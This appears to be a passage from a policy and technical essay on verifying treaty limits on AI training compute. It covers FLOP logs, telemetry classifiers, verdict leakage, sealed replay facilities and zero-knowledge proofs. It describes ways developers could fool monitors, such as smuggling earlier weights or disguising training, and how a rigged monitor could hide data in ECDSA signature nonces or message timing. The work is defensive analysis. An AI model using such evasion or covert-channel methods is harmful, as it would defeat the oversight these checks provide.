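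A bigger source of error is the local count, which the method takes as given. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting it from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip or its power use. Large computing centres already collect such data. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) analyses a month of ten-second readings of floating-point activity, memory and network traffic from every compute node of the Perlmutter supercomputer. But on current GPUs, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, anyone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Even without tampering, a meter that reads 4 percent too high would report a violation in the example run, whose true total is 9.7 × 10^25.

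### The cost of carrying the log

Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for the session identity and 12 for the count. An eight-byte count would overflow in about 13 hours on an accelerator in the example run. The log is 2.8 MB for 100,000 accelerators and about 30 MB for a million. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

That is true of large messages, but not of small ones. An 800-gigabit link takes 28 microseconds to carry a 2.8 MB log. If the example developer makes 100,000 weight updates in 28 days, each update takes 24 seconds. An accelerator that sends 1,000 messages per update would spend only 0.1 percent of its time sending logs, but one that sends 100,000 would spend 12 percent. Mixture-of-experts models are a particular worry because their routers scatter tokens among many accelerators. If the model represents each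 token as 8,192 one-byte numbers, the log is about 340 times as large as the data for one token.

Sending only the entries that have changed would remove most of this overhead. *Delta State Replicated Data Types* (2016) describes a grow-only counter that works this way and can combine several increases from the same source into one. In a training run, though, every entry has changed once the accelerators have averaged their gradients across the cluster, so the next message to each neighbour has to carry nearly the full log. Later messages in the same cycle could be much shorter.

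A monitor would have to be stricter about lost messages than ordinary software, where a missing change usually just leaves a total out of date for a while. In a monitor, a missing change could let computation go uncounted, so the interlock should hold back new data until it has every earlier change from that sender.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting intermediate nodes summarise groups of accelerators. If each of the example's 1,400 racks counted as one source, the log would shrink to 39 kilobytes and take 0.4 microseconds to send. But an unrelated job on a few of a rack's accelerators would then count towards the model.

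### What the log counts and what the law counts

Whether a run stays under a limit also depends on which operations the rule counts. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with exceptions for several kinds of work. The flexHEG log can't exclude the same work, because it tracks which results could have influenced which others, regardless of the work's purpose.

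| Kind of computation | Does the EU include it? | Does the log include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |
| Generating private training examples, including rejected ones | Yes | Yes, unless the accelerator sends nothing afterwards |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No | Yes, if its scores reach the final model |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach a new one (distillation) | No | Yes |
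| Failed experiments | No | Yes, unless the accelerators restart before the real run |
| Testing the model | No | Yes, if the same accelerators then continue the run |

Repeated calculations could easily reverse the verdict in the example. To save memory, a program may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the total. If the developer's figure of 9.7 × 10^25 leaves out these repeats, the hardware performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the log would show a violation even though the developer followed the European definition.

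*Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, would exclude repeated calculations, as the Commission does, on the grounds that they don't make the model more capable. It would also exclude compute spent on discarded versions of a model. Baker and colleagues list a possible compromise in which the FLOP the hardware performs are measured and their ratio to the FLOP the model strictly needs is capped.

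A treaty would do better to limit the FLOP that the hardware performs, and to set the limit a third higher if the negotiators want to allow for recomputation. The monitor would then not need to identify repeated operations. Developers with enough memory to avoid recomputation could do some extra training within the limit, but that drawback seems small compared with the benefit of a verdict that both sides can calculate.

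The Commission's approach is also too imprecise for a treaty. It lets developers choose their own method of estimating compute if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. For an estimate of 9.7 × 10^25, the true total could be as high as 1.26 × 10^26. The European rule does suit a monitor well in one respect, because it counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision.

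The log can also undercount compute. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the Commission would count the compute for all 100. If one accelerator generates them all, its counter already includes the 90 rejected samples when it sends the ten that are kept. But if an accelerator produces only rejected samples and sends nothing, its work never enters the final model's log. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap. It could be closed if the monitors kept the totals from finished sessions and the developer had to assign each total to a model.

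### Earlier computation hidden in outside data

The most serious way to defeat the log is to load the results of earlier computation as if they were ordinary data. A developer could train a model to just under the limit, save its weights, restart the accelerators and reload the weights with every counter at zero. It could also load weights trained on chips that have no monitor.

An honest developer also has to reload saved weights, for example after a crash. Petrie and Aarne therefore allow data that leaves the cluster to carry a signed certificate containing its detailed log, which the interlocks can resume when the data returns. Data without a certificate gets its own entry, with its size and a 32-byte hash. The developer can then account for it in two ways.

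One is an audited origin, in which an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and signs its hash to confirm that people produced it. The other is an enforced delay, in which the auditor only confirms having seen the hash by a certain date, without judging the data. An entry in a public blockchain could also show that the hash existed by then. The data therefore can't contain the results of any computation done after that date.

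Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and delays outside data by three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in successive runs would take at least 30 months. At the speed of the example cluster, ten runs of 29 days with nine delays between them would take about three years, compared with less than ten months without the delays. But after nine months the developer would already have a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The delay is therefore useful if the treaty is meant to slow development, but it does not permanently cap training at 10^26 FLOP.

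A developer might also split one run between two clusters that each stay under the limit and pass gradients between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying this data by a few seconds might be enough to slow such a run. That seems optimistic for very large runs. In the example, where each update takes 24 seconds, a five-second delay would add only about 20 percent to the training time, and less if the clusters exchanged gradients less often. O'Gara and colleagues expect improvements in decentralised training to make such splitting easier. The amount of unexplained data would probably be a better warning sign.

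Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of outside data in without explanation, as long as the log kept a running total. The allowance would have to be well below what a cheat would need to bring in, such as the weights of an earlier model. If the example model and the earlier one each had a trillion weights, the earlier model's weights would take up 2 TB at two bytes each. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train the example model on 16 trillion tokens, or about 65 TB of text at four bytes per token, so the earlier weights would equal about 3 percent of the training data. If they were hidden among that data, an auditor who inspected 100 random pieces would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that contained weights, but would still have to recognise it.

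Audits are a much better defence against smuggled weights than against knowledge smuggled in as text written by a forbidden model. Ten billion tokens of such text would take up only 40 GB and could look like ordinary writing. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data from its count because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, and an auditor trying to certify that people wrote a dataset would have the same difficulty.

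### The burden on reinforcement learning and synthetic data

These precautions would also hinder honest developers, especially in reinforcement learning. The log can easily cover the computation when monitored accelerators generate the model's answers, but the rewards may depend on something outside the cluster, such as an ordinary processor that runs the model's code, a web search or a person's opinion. Training this way would be impossible if developers had to wait three months for each reply, and no auditor could inspect them all.

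The allowance for unexplained data would cover simple rewards, because a billion pass-or-fail results at one byte each come to 1 GB, far too little to hold a large model. But a billion web pages of 10 kilobytes each would come to 10 TB, five times the size of the example model's weights. Developers who train models to use tools that return this much data would have to bring the tools' servers inside the monitored boundary or store the web pages months in advance. They would also have to wait until conversations with users were three months old before training on them without an audit.

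Synthetic data causes a different problem because training examples written by one model for another carry the log of everything that went into the first model. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and then trains a second model on its answers with another 6 × 10^25, the second model's log shows at least 1.2 × 10^26 and exceeds the limit. Under the European rules, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate the answers toward the second model's total if the answers were private, but not the compute used to train the first model.

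The flexHEG count would keep growing from one generation of models to the next, so a developer that always used its latest model to produce data for its successor would eventually reach the limit even if its runs never got bigger. The parties could exempt parent models, as the Commission does, but then a developer could build up capability through a chain of models that each complied with the rule. The parties would have to decide whether to limit a single run or everything that led up to it.

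### Telling training from other work

Some rules don't involve a total. A treaty might allow a cluster to answer users' questions but not to train models. The monitor could then use a classifier, a program that learns to recognise types of work from labelled examples. Petrie and Aarne list signals the classifier could use without the developer's help, including clock cycles, power use, memory use and the pattern of communication between accelerators.

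Network traffic within a server is of limited use for telling training from inference, because both split work among neighbouring chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points this out but still gives the method a medium feasibility rating. It gives a low rating to counting the accelerators in each job, because a state that controls a whole data centre can divide a large job into smaller, innocent-looking ones.

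In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the systematic test against disguised work that Ansari had found missing in April 2026. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from laptop chips to the B200. Once a second they read nine standard counters covering power, temperature, clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, and PCIe traffic. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the GPU, whereas Rahman and Tajdari note that an earlier method based on a detailed profiling tool made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

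The classifier judged 30-second stretches from runs that it had not seen before:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stretches it labelled correctly | 98.2% |
| Training that it detected | 98.9% |
| Other work that it mistook for training | 3.1% |
| "Training" labels that were correct | 97.4% |

It also worked on types of GPU that were missing from its training data, with at least 99.4 percent accuracy.

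Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs completely missed some kinds of disguised training. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen. To estimate how well it would detect new disguises, they repeatedly retrained it without one type and tested it on that type. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, not counting attackers who had studied the classifier. It caught disguises that spread training over several GPUs at least 99.6 percent of the time.

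Detection works partly because training uses so much energy. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because of the backward pass. A developer can spread that work out or mix it with other jobs, but this slows training. If hidden training could occupy only a tenth of the example cluster's time, a 29-day run would take more than nine months.

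Still, these results come from servers with at most eight GPUs, and they assume that the counter readings can be trusted. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of on-chip counters, since software under the operator's control reads them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs protected counters, signed readings and a way to confirm that nobody has replaced the classifier.

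Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because an accelerator generating answers for a training run does much the same work as one generating answers for customers. The two differ in where the answers go next. The chip's power and memory use don't show this, but the FLOP log does, because it tracks data from one accelerator to another. Enforcing a ban on training would therefore require both methods.

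### False alarms and rare violations

Even with an error rate of 3 percent, most of a monitor's alarms could be false, because most of the activity it checks will be legitimate. If one stretch in 100 is hidden training, then out of 10,000 stretches the classifier would correctly flag 99 of the 100 that contain training and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900. About three in four alarms would be false, and a large cluster would produce many false alarms.

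The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more violations. It could also wait for several suspicious stretches in a row. That would help with random errors, but a legitimate job that resembles training might still set off the alarm for as long as it runs. The verifier could also compare a chip's activity with recordings of its declared work instead of with training in general, as Kimpson (2026) did with electrical current in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

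### When the developer knows the rules

Rahman and Tajdari also tested attackers who had full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and detection became much less reliable. Even after retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught fewer than half the cases of the hardest new type. The researchers describe this level of attacker knowledge as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

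Under a treaty, the developer would normally have a copy of the classifier, because rival governments would trust a monitor only if they could inspect its code. The developer could then use its own machines to test ways of disguising a training run until one worked. Petrie and Aarne recognise that keeping the classifier secret would be difficult against a state and impossible under agreements that depend on openness.

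They suggest updating the classifier from time to time and running the new version on old records, so a developer that evades the current version could still be caught by a later one. The records would need little storage. Nine counters at four bytes each, read once a second, produce 87 MB per accelerator over the 28-day run, or 8.7 TB for the whole cluster. Rechecking old records could deter a government that wants to appear compliant for years, but it would matter little to one that needs to hide its work only until the model is finished.

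A language model could handle rules that are too vague for a simple classifier. Petrie and Aarne imagine one that runs inside the data centre and reads the accelerators' instructions and usage statistics, looking for signs of disguise. Running it locally would reassure the developer that its secrets were not leaking. But the developer writes much of what the model would read and could try to mislead it, for instance with false labels in the code. The two sides would also find it hard to check why the model reached its conclusion. It would be safer to use a language model to choose which parts of the record deserve a closer look than to let it decide whether the developer has broken a treaty.

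### Disputing a verdict

A developer wrongly accused of training could clear its name by revealing what its chips were really doing, and would look guilty if it refused. But that information might be exactly what the monitor was supposed to keep secret.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless job that sets off the same false alarm. This would show that the classifier can make that mistake, but not that it did so in the disputed case. A guilty developer could also look for harmless jobs that resemble its forbidden one. Such an example can help correct the classifier, but it shouldn't be enough to close a case.

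Replaying part of the disputed work inside a protected monitor would provide better evidence. *Verde* (2025) shows how to keep the replay small when two parties have run the same training program and disagree about the result. A referee finds the first training step where their records differ, then the first operation that differs within that step, and reruns only that operation. This reduces the referee's computation and communication by a factor of about 100 compared with rerunning the whole step. If each round of questions halved the number of steps left to search, 17 rounds would be enough to find one disputed step among 100,000.

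*TAO* (2025) adapts this kind of search to GPUs that give slightly different answers because of rounding. The party challenging a result repeats each section of the computation and checks whether its answers differ from the original ones by more than limits measured beforehand for each type of operation. The search then narrows to a section that exceeds its limits, and continues until a single operation remains.

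These methods can show whether an accelerator performed the operations in its record, but not whether those operations amount to forbidden training, which depends on the wording of the rule. A treaty verifier wouldn't have its own copy of the run, so the protected replay would have to supply a result for comparison.

If a question needs human judgement, Petrie and colleagues would let a representative of the verifier read the detailed records in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. They add that an AI agent might one day do this with stronger guarantees of secrecy. Human inspection should probably be the last resort, because even one remembered architectural trick could be valuable to a rival.

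Somebody also has to make the final decision. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve that classification, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Rival states have no such authority above them, so a treaty would have to create a panel and set deadlines for it.

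The deadlines would need to be short. If the example run stopped for a two-week investigation, a false alarm would delay it by half its planned length. If it continued, a guilty developer might finish the model before the panel decided. Interlocks that can block data offer a compromise. Petrie and colleagues describe rules that prevent a model from leaving monitored hardware, and the parties could apply such a rule to any model under dispute. Training could continue, but the developer couldn't take the weights out of the cluster until the panel decided.

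## Releasing the verdict without the secrets

The verdict has to leave the data centre to be useful to the verifier, but whatever leaves could carry secrets. O'Gara and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off. A monitor that reads only performance counters may collect too little data to classify the work with confidence. One that can read the accelerator's memory can check much more, but every extra kind of access raises the risk of a leak and gives attackers more to target.

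| What the monitor reads | What it can help to verify | What a complete leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counts and power use | Total FLOP | The size and efficiency of the run |
| Traffic between racks | Which racks worked together | Gradients, and how the developer divided up the model |
| Samples of memory | Whether the accelerators did the declared arithmetic | Pieces of the weights and training data |
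| Everything needed for a replay | What kind of training took place | The whole model, its data and the training method |

Leaks would harm more than the developer, because they could intensify a race that an agreement was meant to slow. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a rival who learned of a breakthrough from a leak could speed up its own work, and that the fear of leaks alone might make developers rush.

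Secrets could leak through the verdict itself, through data that a rigged monitor hides in its messages, or through a break-in. Each route needs a different defence.

### What a truthful answer reveals

One monitor could collect the final FLOP log over encrypted links, add up its 100,000 entries and sign a statement that the total is below 10^26. This statement would be the summary claim that Petrie and colleagues propose.

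A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a rival already knows that the developer trained on 16 trillion tokens. Using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the rival could calculate from the exact total of 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP that the model has about 1.01 trillion weights. If the rival learned only that the total was below 10^26 FLOP, it could conclude that the model has at most 1.04 trillion weights, but the actual number could be a tenth of that.

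This protection disappears if the verifier can choose the limit and keep asking. From the number of chips and the dates, the verifier knows that the total lies between 0 and 2.4 × 10^26. It can ask about the midpoint of that range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 × 10^25? | Yes | 0 to 12 × 10^25 |
| Below 6 × 10^25? | No | 6 to 12 × 10^25 |
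| Below 9 × 10^25? | No | 9 to 12 × 10^25 |
| Below 10.5 × 10^25? | Yes | 9 to 10.5 × 10^25 |
| Below 9.75 × 10^25? | Yes | 9 to 9.75 × 10^25 |
| Below 9.375 × 10^25? | No | 9.375 to 9.75 × 10^25 |
| Below 9.5625 × 10^25? | No | 9.5625 to 9.75 × 10^25 |

After n questions, the width of the range is:

width = 2.4 × 10^26 ÷ 2^n

Seven questions narrow the total to a range about 2 percent as wide as the total itself, and ten narrow it to a quarter of a percent. The treaty should therefore fix the limit in advance and allow one answer per model. The monitor's record of having answered must also survive a power cut, or the verifier's accomplices could restart the monitor and ask again. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a suitable component, the monotonic counter, which can only count up and keeps its value when the power is off.

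Regular progress reports can leak nearly as much, even if the verifier always asks the same question. A verifier that wants early warning might ask every day whether the run has passed 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the answer changes between the reports at the end of days 14 and 15. The verifier can calculate from this that utilization lies between 38.6 and 41.3 percent, and that a 28-day run will total between 9.3 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Weekly reports would widen the utilization range to 27.6 to 41.3 percent, but the warning could come almost a week late.

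The parties should also prohibit questions about parts of the cluster, because a verifier could eventually isolate the work of a single rack by comparing answers about all 1,400 racks with answers about 1,399 of them.

### Stopping a rigged monitor from smuggling data out

The developer also has to consider that the monitor itself might be compromised, perhaps because someone planted a backdoor during manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a publicly acknowledged backdoor so that officials could listen to calls. Worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use.

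The simplest protection is to give the monitor no outside connection of its own. It sends each message to the developer's computer, which inspects and forwards it. This fits O'Gara and colleagues' recommendation that data should leave only with the hardware owner's knowledge and consent. The developer can't alter a certificate without invalidating its signature. The developer can refuse to forward one, but the verifier would notice the gap and could treat it as a failed check.

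The monitor must sign its messages without encrypting them, so that the developer can inspect what they contain. Encrypted text looks random, so the developer couldn't tell whether an encrypted message contained a verdict or a stolen piece of the model. If the certificate has to stay hidden from third parties, the developer can encrypt it after reading it.

A fixed format limits how much secret data a certificate can leak. A certificate might consist of one byte for the verdict, 32 for a salted hash that identifies the model, eight for the date and 64 for the signature, for a total of 105 bytes. The developer can work out what the first 41 bytes should be and reject any certificate that differs. Even if all 105 bytes carried stolen data, leaking the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-weight model would take 19 billion certificates.

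Small secrets are harder to protect. An encryption key is only 32 bytes, and a rival that had already copied the developer's encrypted weights would need only that key to read them. Frequent messages also add up. If each of the 100,000 monitors sent the verifier a 64-byte signature every minute, the signatures alone would total 258 GB over the 28-day run, about an eighth of the size of the model. One combined certificate for the whole run is much safer.

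The signature is the best hiding place in the certificate because the developer can't predict it. ECDSA, a widely used signature method, requires a fresh random number k for every message. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, like hours on a clock. Anyone who knows d can rearrange the formula to recover the random number k. A rigged monitor could therefore replace k with 32 bytes of disguised secrets, and the signature would still pass every check. An accomplice who had kept a copy of the private key could then read the secrets.

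An accomplice without the key could receive a little less. The monitor would try random numbers until the last 16 bits of the signature matched 16 bits of the secret, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described such hidden channels in the early 1980s, after working on equipment for verifying arms-control treaties.

Deterministic signatures close part of this gap. The monitor calculates k from the message and the private key by a fixed formula, so signing the same message twice gives the same signature. The developer can test this, but can't check that the monitor used the agreed formula without the private key. A rigged monitor could use a different formula that also gives consistent signatures.

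Some signature methods, including RSA with fixed padding and the newer BLS, allow only one valid signature for each message and public key. A monitor using either method can't hide data in a valid signature, because there are no alternatives to choose from. However, a large quantum computer could break both RSA and BLS. ML-DSA, the main American standard designed to resist such computers, allows many valid signatures for the same message.

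With ECDSA, the monitor and the developer can also choose the random number together. The method relies on a public point G on a mathematical curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The monitor picks a secret random number a and sends the developer a × G, which fixes a without revealing it.
2. The developer picks its own random number b and sends it to the monitor.
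3. The monitor signs the message using k = a + b.
4. The developer adds b × G to the value it received in the first step and checks that the result matches r.

The monitor has to fix a before it receives b, so it can't choose k to encode a hidden message. The developer never learns a, so it can't work out the private key. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets already use a version of this exchange. A rigged monitor could still fake a failure and start again whenever the result didn't fit its hidden message. By rejecting half of all results, it could leak about one bit per signature, so the developer should count failed attempts and replace a monitor that has too many.

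A message's timing can also carry information. A monitor that could send its certificate at any of 1,024 moments could signal ten bits. The developer can prevent this by holding every certificate until a fixed hour. An interlock could also signal by slightly delaying the accelerator's own traffic. The developer would have to counter this by cleaning up the traffic at the edge of the data centre.

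### Limiting what an intruder could steal

Even a monitor that works as intended is a target for attackers, because it handles data that the developer would otherwise keep private. The best defence is to process that data inside the monitor and delete it as soon as possible. For example, a monitor that checks a matrix product can delete the matrices after the check and keep only the result. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips could enforce a rule locally, so that less information has to leave them.

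Some records have to last longer, and the monitor would probably store them encrypted on the developer's own disks. The monitor can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing the key every hour. The new key is a hash of the old one, mixed with a fresh random number, and the monitor then erases the old key. Since nobody can work back from a hash, an intruder who steals the current key can't use it to read records encrypted with earlier keys.

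Once the keys are erased, old records can't be rechecked when a better classifier becomes available. The two sides could agree to keep some keys longer than others, depending on what the records contain. Counter readings reveal little, so the monitor could keep their key for years. Keys for samples of weights or training data should be erased as soon as the replay that needs them is done.

The monitor should also erase its keys if someone breaks in. In Petrie and colleagues' design, any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both the monitor and the accelerator, including the signing key. O'Gara and colleagues note that commercial security modules already erase keys in this way. The signing key should be separate from the keys that encrypt data, because a stolen signing key lets someone forge verdicts, while a stolen encryption key exposes the developer's secrets.

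An intruder may be able to learn a chip's secrets without opening it, by measuring a side channel. This is an unintended signal, such as the time or power the chip uses, that depends on the secret data inside. Suppose a monitor checks a 32-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first error. A guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail, so an intruder can find that byte in at most 256 attempts and then move on to the next. Finding the whole password this way takes at most 8,192 attempts, while guessing it without the timing signal would take more than anyone could make.

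Designers can prevent this by making the program compare all 32 bytes every time. Power use is harder to disguise. One method splits a key into random parts and never brings them together, so the power reading at any moment reveals little about the key. O'Gara and colleagues favour a small, separate module for keys because it doesn't share fast memory with other programs. Such sharing is a common source of leaks. The module's designers also have a better chance of proving mathematically that certain attacks will fail. O'Gara and colleagues warn, however, that attackers now use machine learning to defeat established defences.

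### Replaying the work in a sealed facility

The monitors would have fewer secrets to protect if they only recorded hashes and the checking happened elsewhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates the two jobs. Devices on the network record evidence and commit to it, and an isolated cluster like the one in Shavit's scheme examines a random sample.

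In the example, the sample might be the 63 weight updates that would expose a developer who had falsified one in 20. Neither side should choose them, because the developer would avoid the updates it had falsified and the verifier might pick the most revealing ones. Xia and colleagues describe a fair method for their fine-tuning audit. After the company has sealed its records, the auditor hashes them together with the next value from a public source of random numbers and uses the result to select the sample.

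The developer then has to bring everything needed to repeat those updates. Xia and colleagues found that the weights alone aren't enough. The replay also needs the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. For a trillion-weight model, the weights take up 2 TB, and two running averages per weight add 8 TB at four bytes each. At 10 TB per update, the 63 updates would need about 630 TB, which the developer could deliver on drives.

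Both sides would guard the building and inspect the equipment. A rack of accelerators would repeat the updates, and a much simpler device would hash the results, compare them with the commitments and release one answer. MIRI's design also separates the machines that rerun the work from minimal trusted devices that hash, compare and control what information leaves. The developer can therefore tolerate some doubt about the accelerators, which are too complex to inspect fully, as long as information can leave only through the simple device. The verifier could test the equipment by mixing in a few records that both sides know to be wrong.

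Afterwards, the accelerators and drives would have to stay in the building or be destroyed there, because erased memory may still hold traces. The guards would also need to screen the building's power supply and radio emissions, since both could act as side channels.

The drawback is that the facility brings the developer's most valuable secrets together in a building where a rival has guards. A successful theft there would be far worse than the loss of one monitor's data. Still, guarding one building is a more familiar task than securing 100,000 monitors that hold fragments of the model. Baker and colleagues say that clusters two sides could secure jointly still have to be built, but this requires no new accelerators, and most of the difficulty is in organisation and inspection.

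### Proofs that need no trusted processor

MIRI's fallback, if the technology matures, is zero-knowledge proofs. These let a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The developer can produce the proof on any machine and the verifier can check it on its own computer, so neither has to trust the other's hardware.

The developer first commits to the model's weights, then expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for language models. Matrix multiplication translates directly into additions and multiplications. For functions that are harder to express this way, such as exponentials, the equations refer to a public table of inputs and outputs.

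The proof then combines the equations into polynomials, expressions built from powers of a variable, which match only if every equation holds. Checking them at one random point is almost as reliable as checking them everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so with a point chosen from 2^128 numbers, the chance of missing an error is below 1 in 10^32. Freivalds' test of matrix products works on a similar principle. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the weights.

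Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular answer. Its developers, who include researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, suggest that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

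They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost per GPU, compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
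| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |

The speed probably comes from proving many requests together. For a single request with a 1,024-token prompt, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, gives a proving time of 58.8 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

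These figures are for inference, not training. FlashProve would still be useful under a treaty that allowed a cluster to run only approved models, although Infobae lists several limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so the ordinary model's answer might differ slightly from the proven one. It hides the weights but not the architecture, which a developer would also want to keep secret. The time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights, and the prototype doesn't address this side channel.

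### How far proofs of training have come

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. Each update changes the weights, so a commitment that takes 39 minutes to compute can't be reused across millions of requests, as it can in inference. In the example run, it would be out of date after 24 seconds.

The largest model with a published proof of a training step has 13 billion weights. That proof, from *VeriLoRA* (2025), covers only the limited kind of fine-tuning used in ReplayAudit, which trains small added matrices. Proving one step took about 250 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning.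 Its method also combines the proofs for a whole run into a single 4.1 MB proof, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second.

Proofs that cover the training of every weight exist only for much smaller models. Liang and colleagues report that a system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one training step of a trillion-weight model would take nearly three years, before accounting for the much larger batches in frontier training.

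Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses a set of texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, they estimate 131 seconds for the operations they measured. They reached this estimate by measuring the parts separately on synthetic inputs and adding up the results.

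This method suits a treaty that requires safety evaluations, but it can't show how much computation the training took or what data went into it. Its answers can also leak secrets, even if the proof doesn't. A model usually predicts a text better if it saw that text in training, and Liang and colleagues propose using this to audit training data. But a rival free to choose the texts could find out which books or code the developer had trained on. The parties would have to agree on which kinds of text to allow and limit the number of questions.

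Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times for proving a whole training run, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite as the prevailing figure. At that rate, proving one of the example's 100,000 updates would take five times as much compute as the whole run. If proofs of training ever became as efficient as FlashProve, proving 63 updates would add only 4.5 percent to the run's compute.

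Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could make proofs practical sooner. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, and a separate device would record hashes of the traffic between servers. When the auditor challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary GPUs and feed the results into a proof program. That program would check that the results matched the published hashes, then recompute a few randomly chosen entries using the same 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic as the GPU.

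The paper estimates that the system would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs would have to run deterministically, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. It describes the overhead as roughly 100,000 times lower than the prevailing estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the paper's figure excludes the overhead of producing the proofs. It also assumes that the auditor checks only samples, so a small amount of falsified arithmetic could go undetected. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or NVLink traffic, which rules out much of current frontier training.

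The design needs the traffic recorder because, without independent monitoring of the chips, a developer could commit to a computation that its chips never performed, produce a valid proof of it, and use the chips for something else. Proofs can remove the need to trust the processor that checks the arithmetic, but not the need to observe the chips themselves.

Proofs will probably get faster. A report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* says real-time proofs of inference for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, and mentions groups extending the technique to training compute. Zero-knowledge proofs could already handle the last step of a FLOP count, which involves very little arithmetic. Each monitor would sign a commitment to its own count and give the developer the count itself. If these are Pedersen commitments, anyone can combine all 100,000 into a commitment to the total.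 The developer would then use a standard proof of a few kilobytes to show that the hidden total is below 10^26.

No single monitor would have to collect the whole log, and the verifier could itself check the addition. But each commitment contains a random number, and a rigged monitor could hide data in it, as it could in a signature. To prevent this, the developer would have to help choose all 100,000 random numbers.

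## Protecting the monitor from its owner and its maker

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the monitor that signs it. The developer owns the monitor and keeps it on its own premises, so a capable developer with enough unsupervised time could copy the signing key or feed the monitor false data. The monitor's maker could hide a circuit in the chip during manufacture. Protecting the monitor from its owner mostly requires enclosures, while catching a dishonest maker requires inspection and duplication.

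### Seals, meshes and radio

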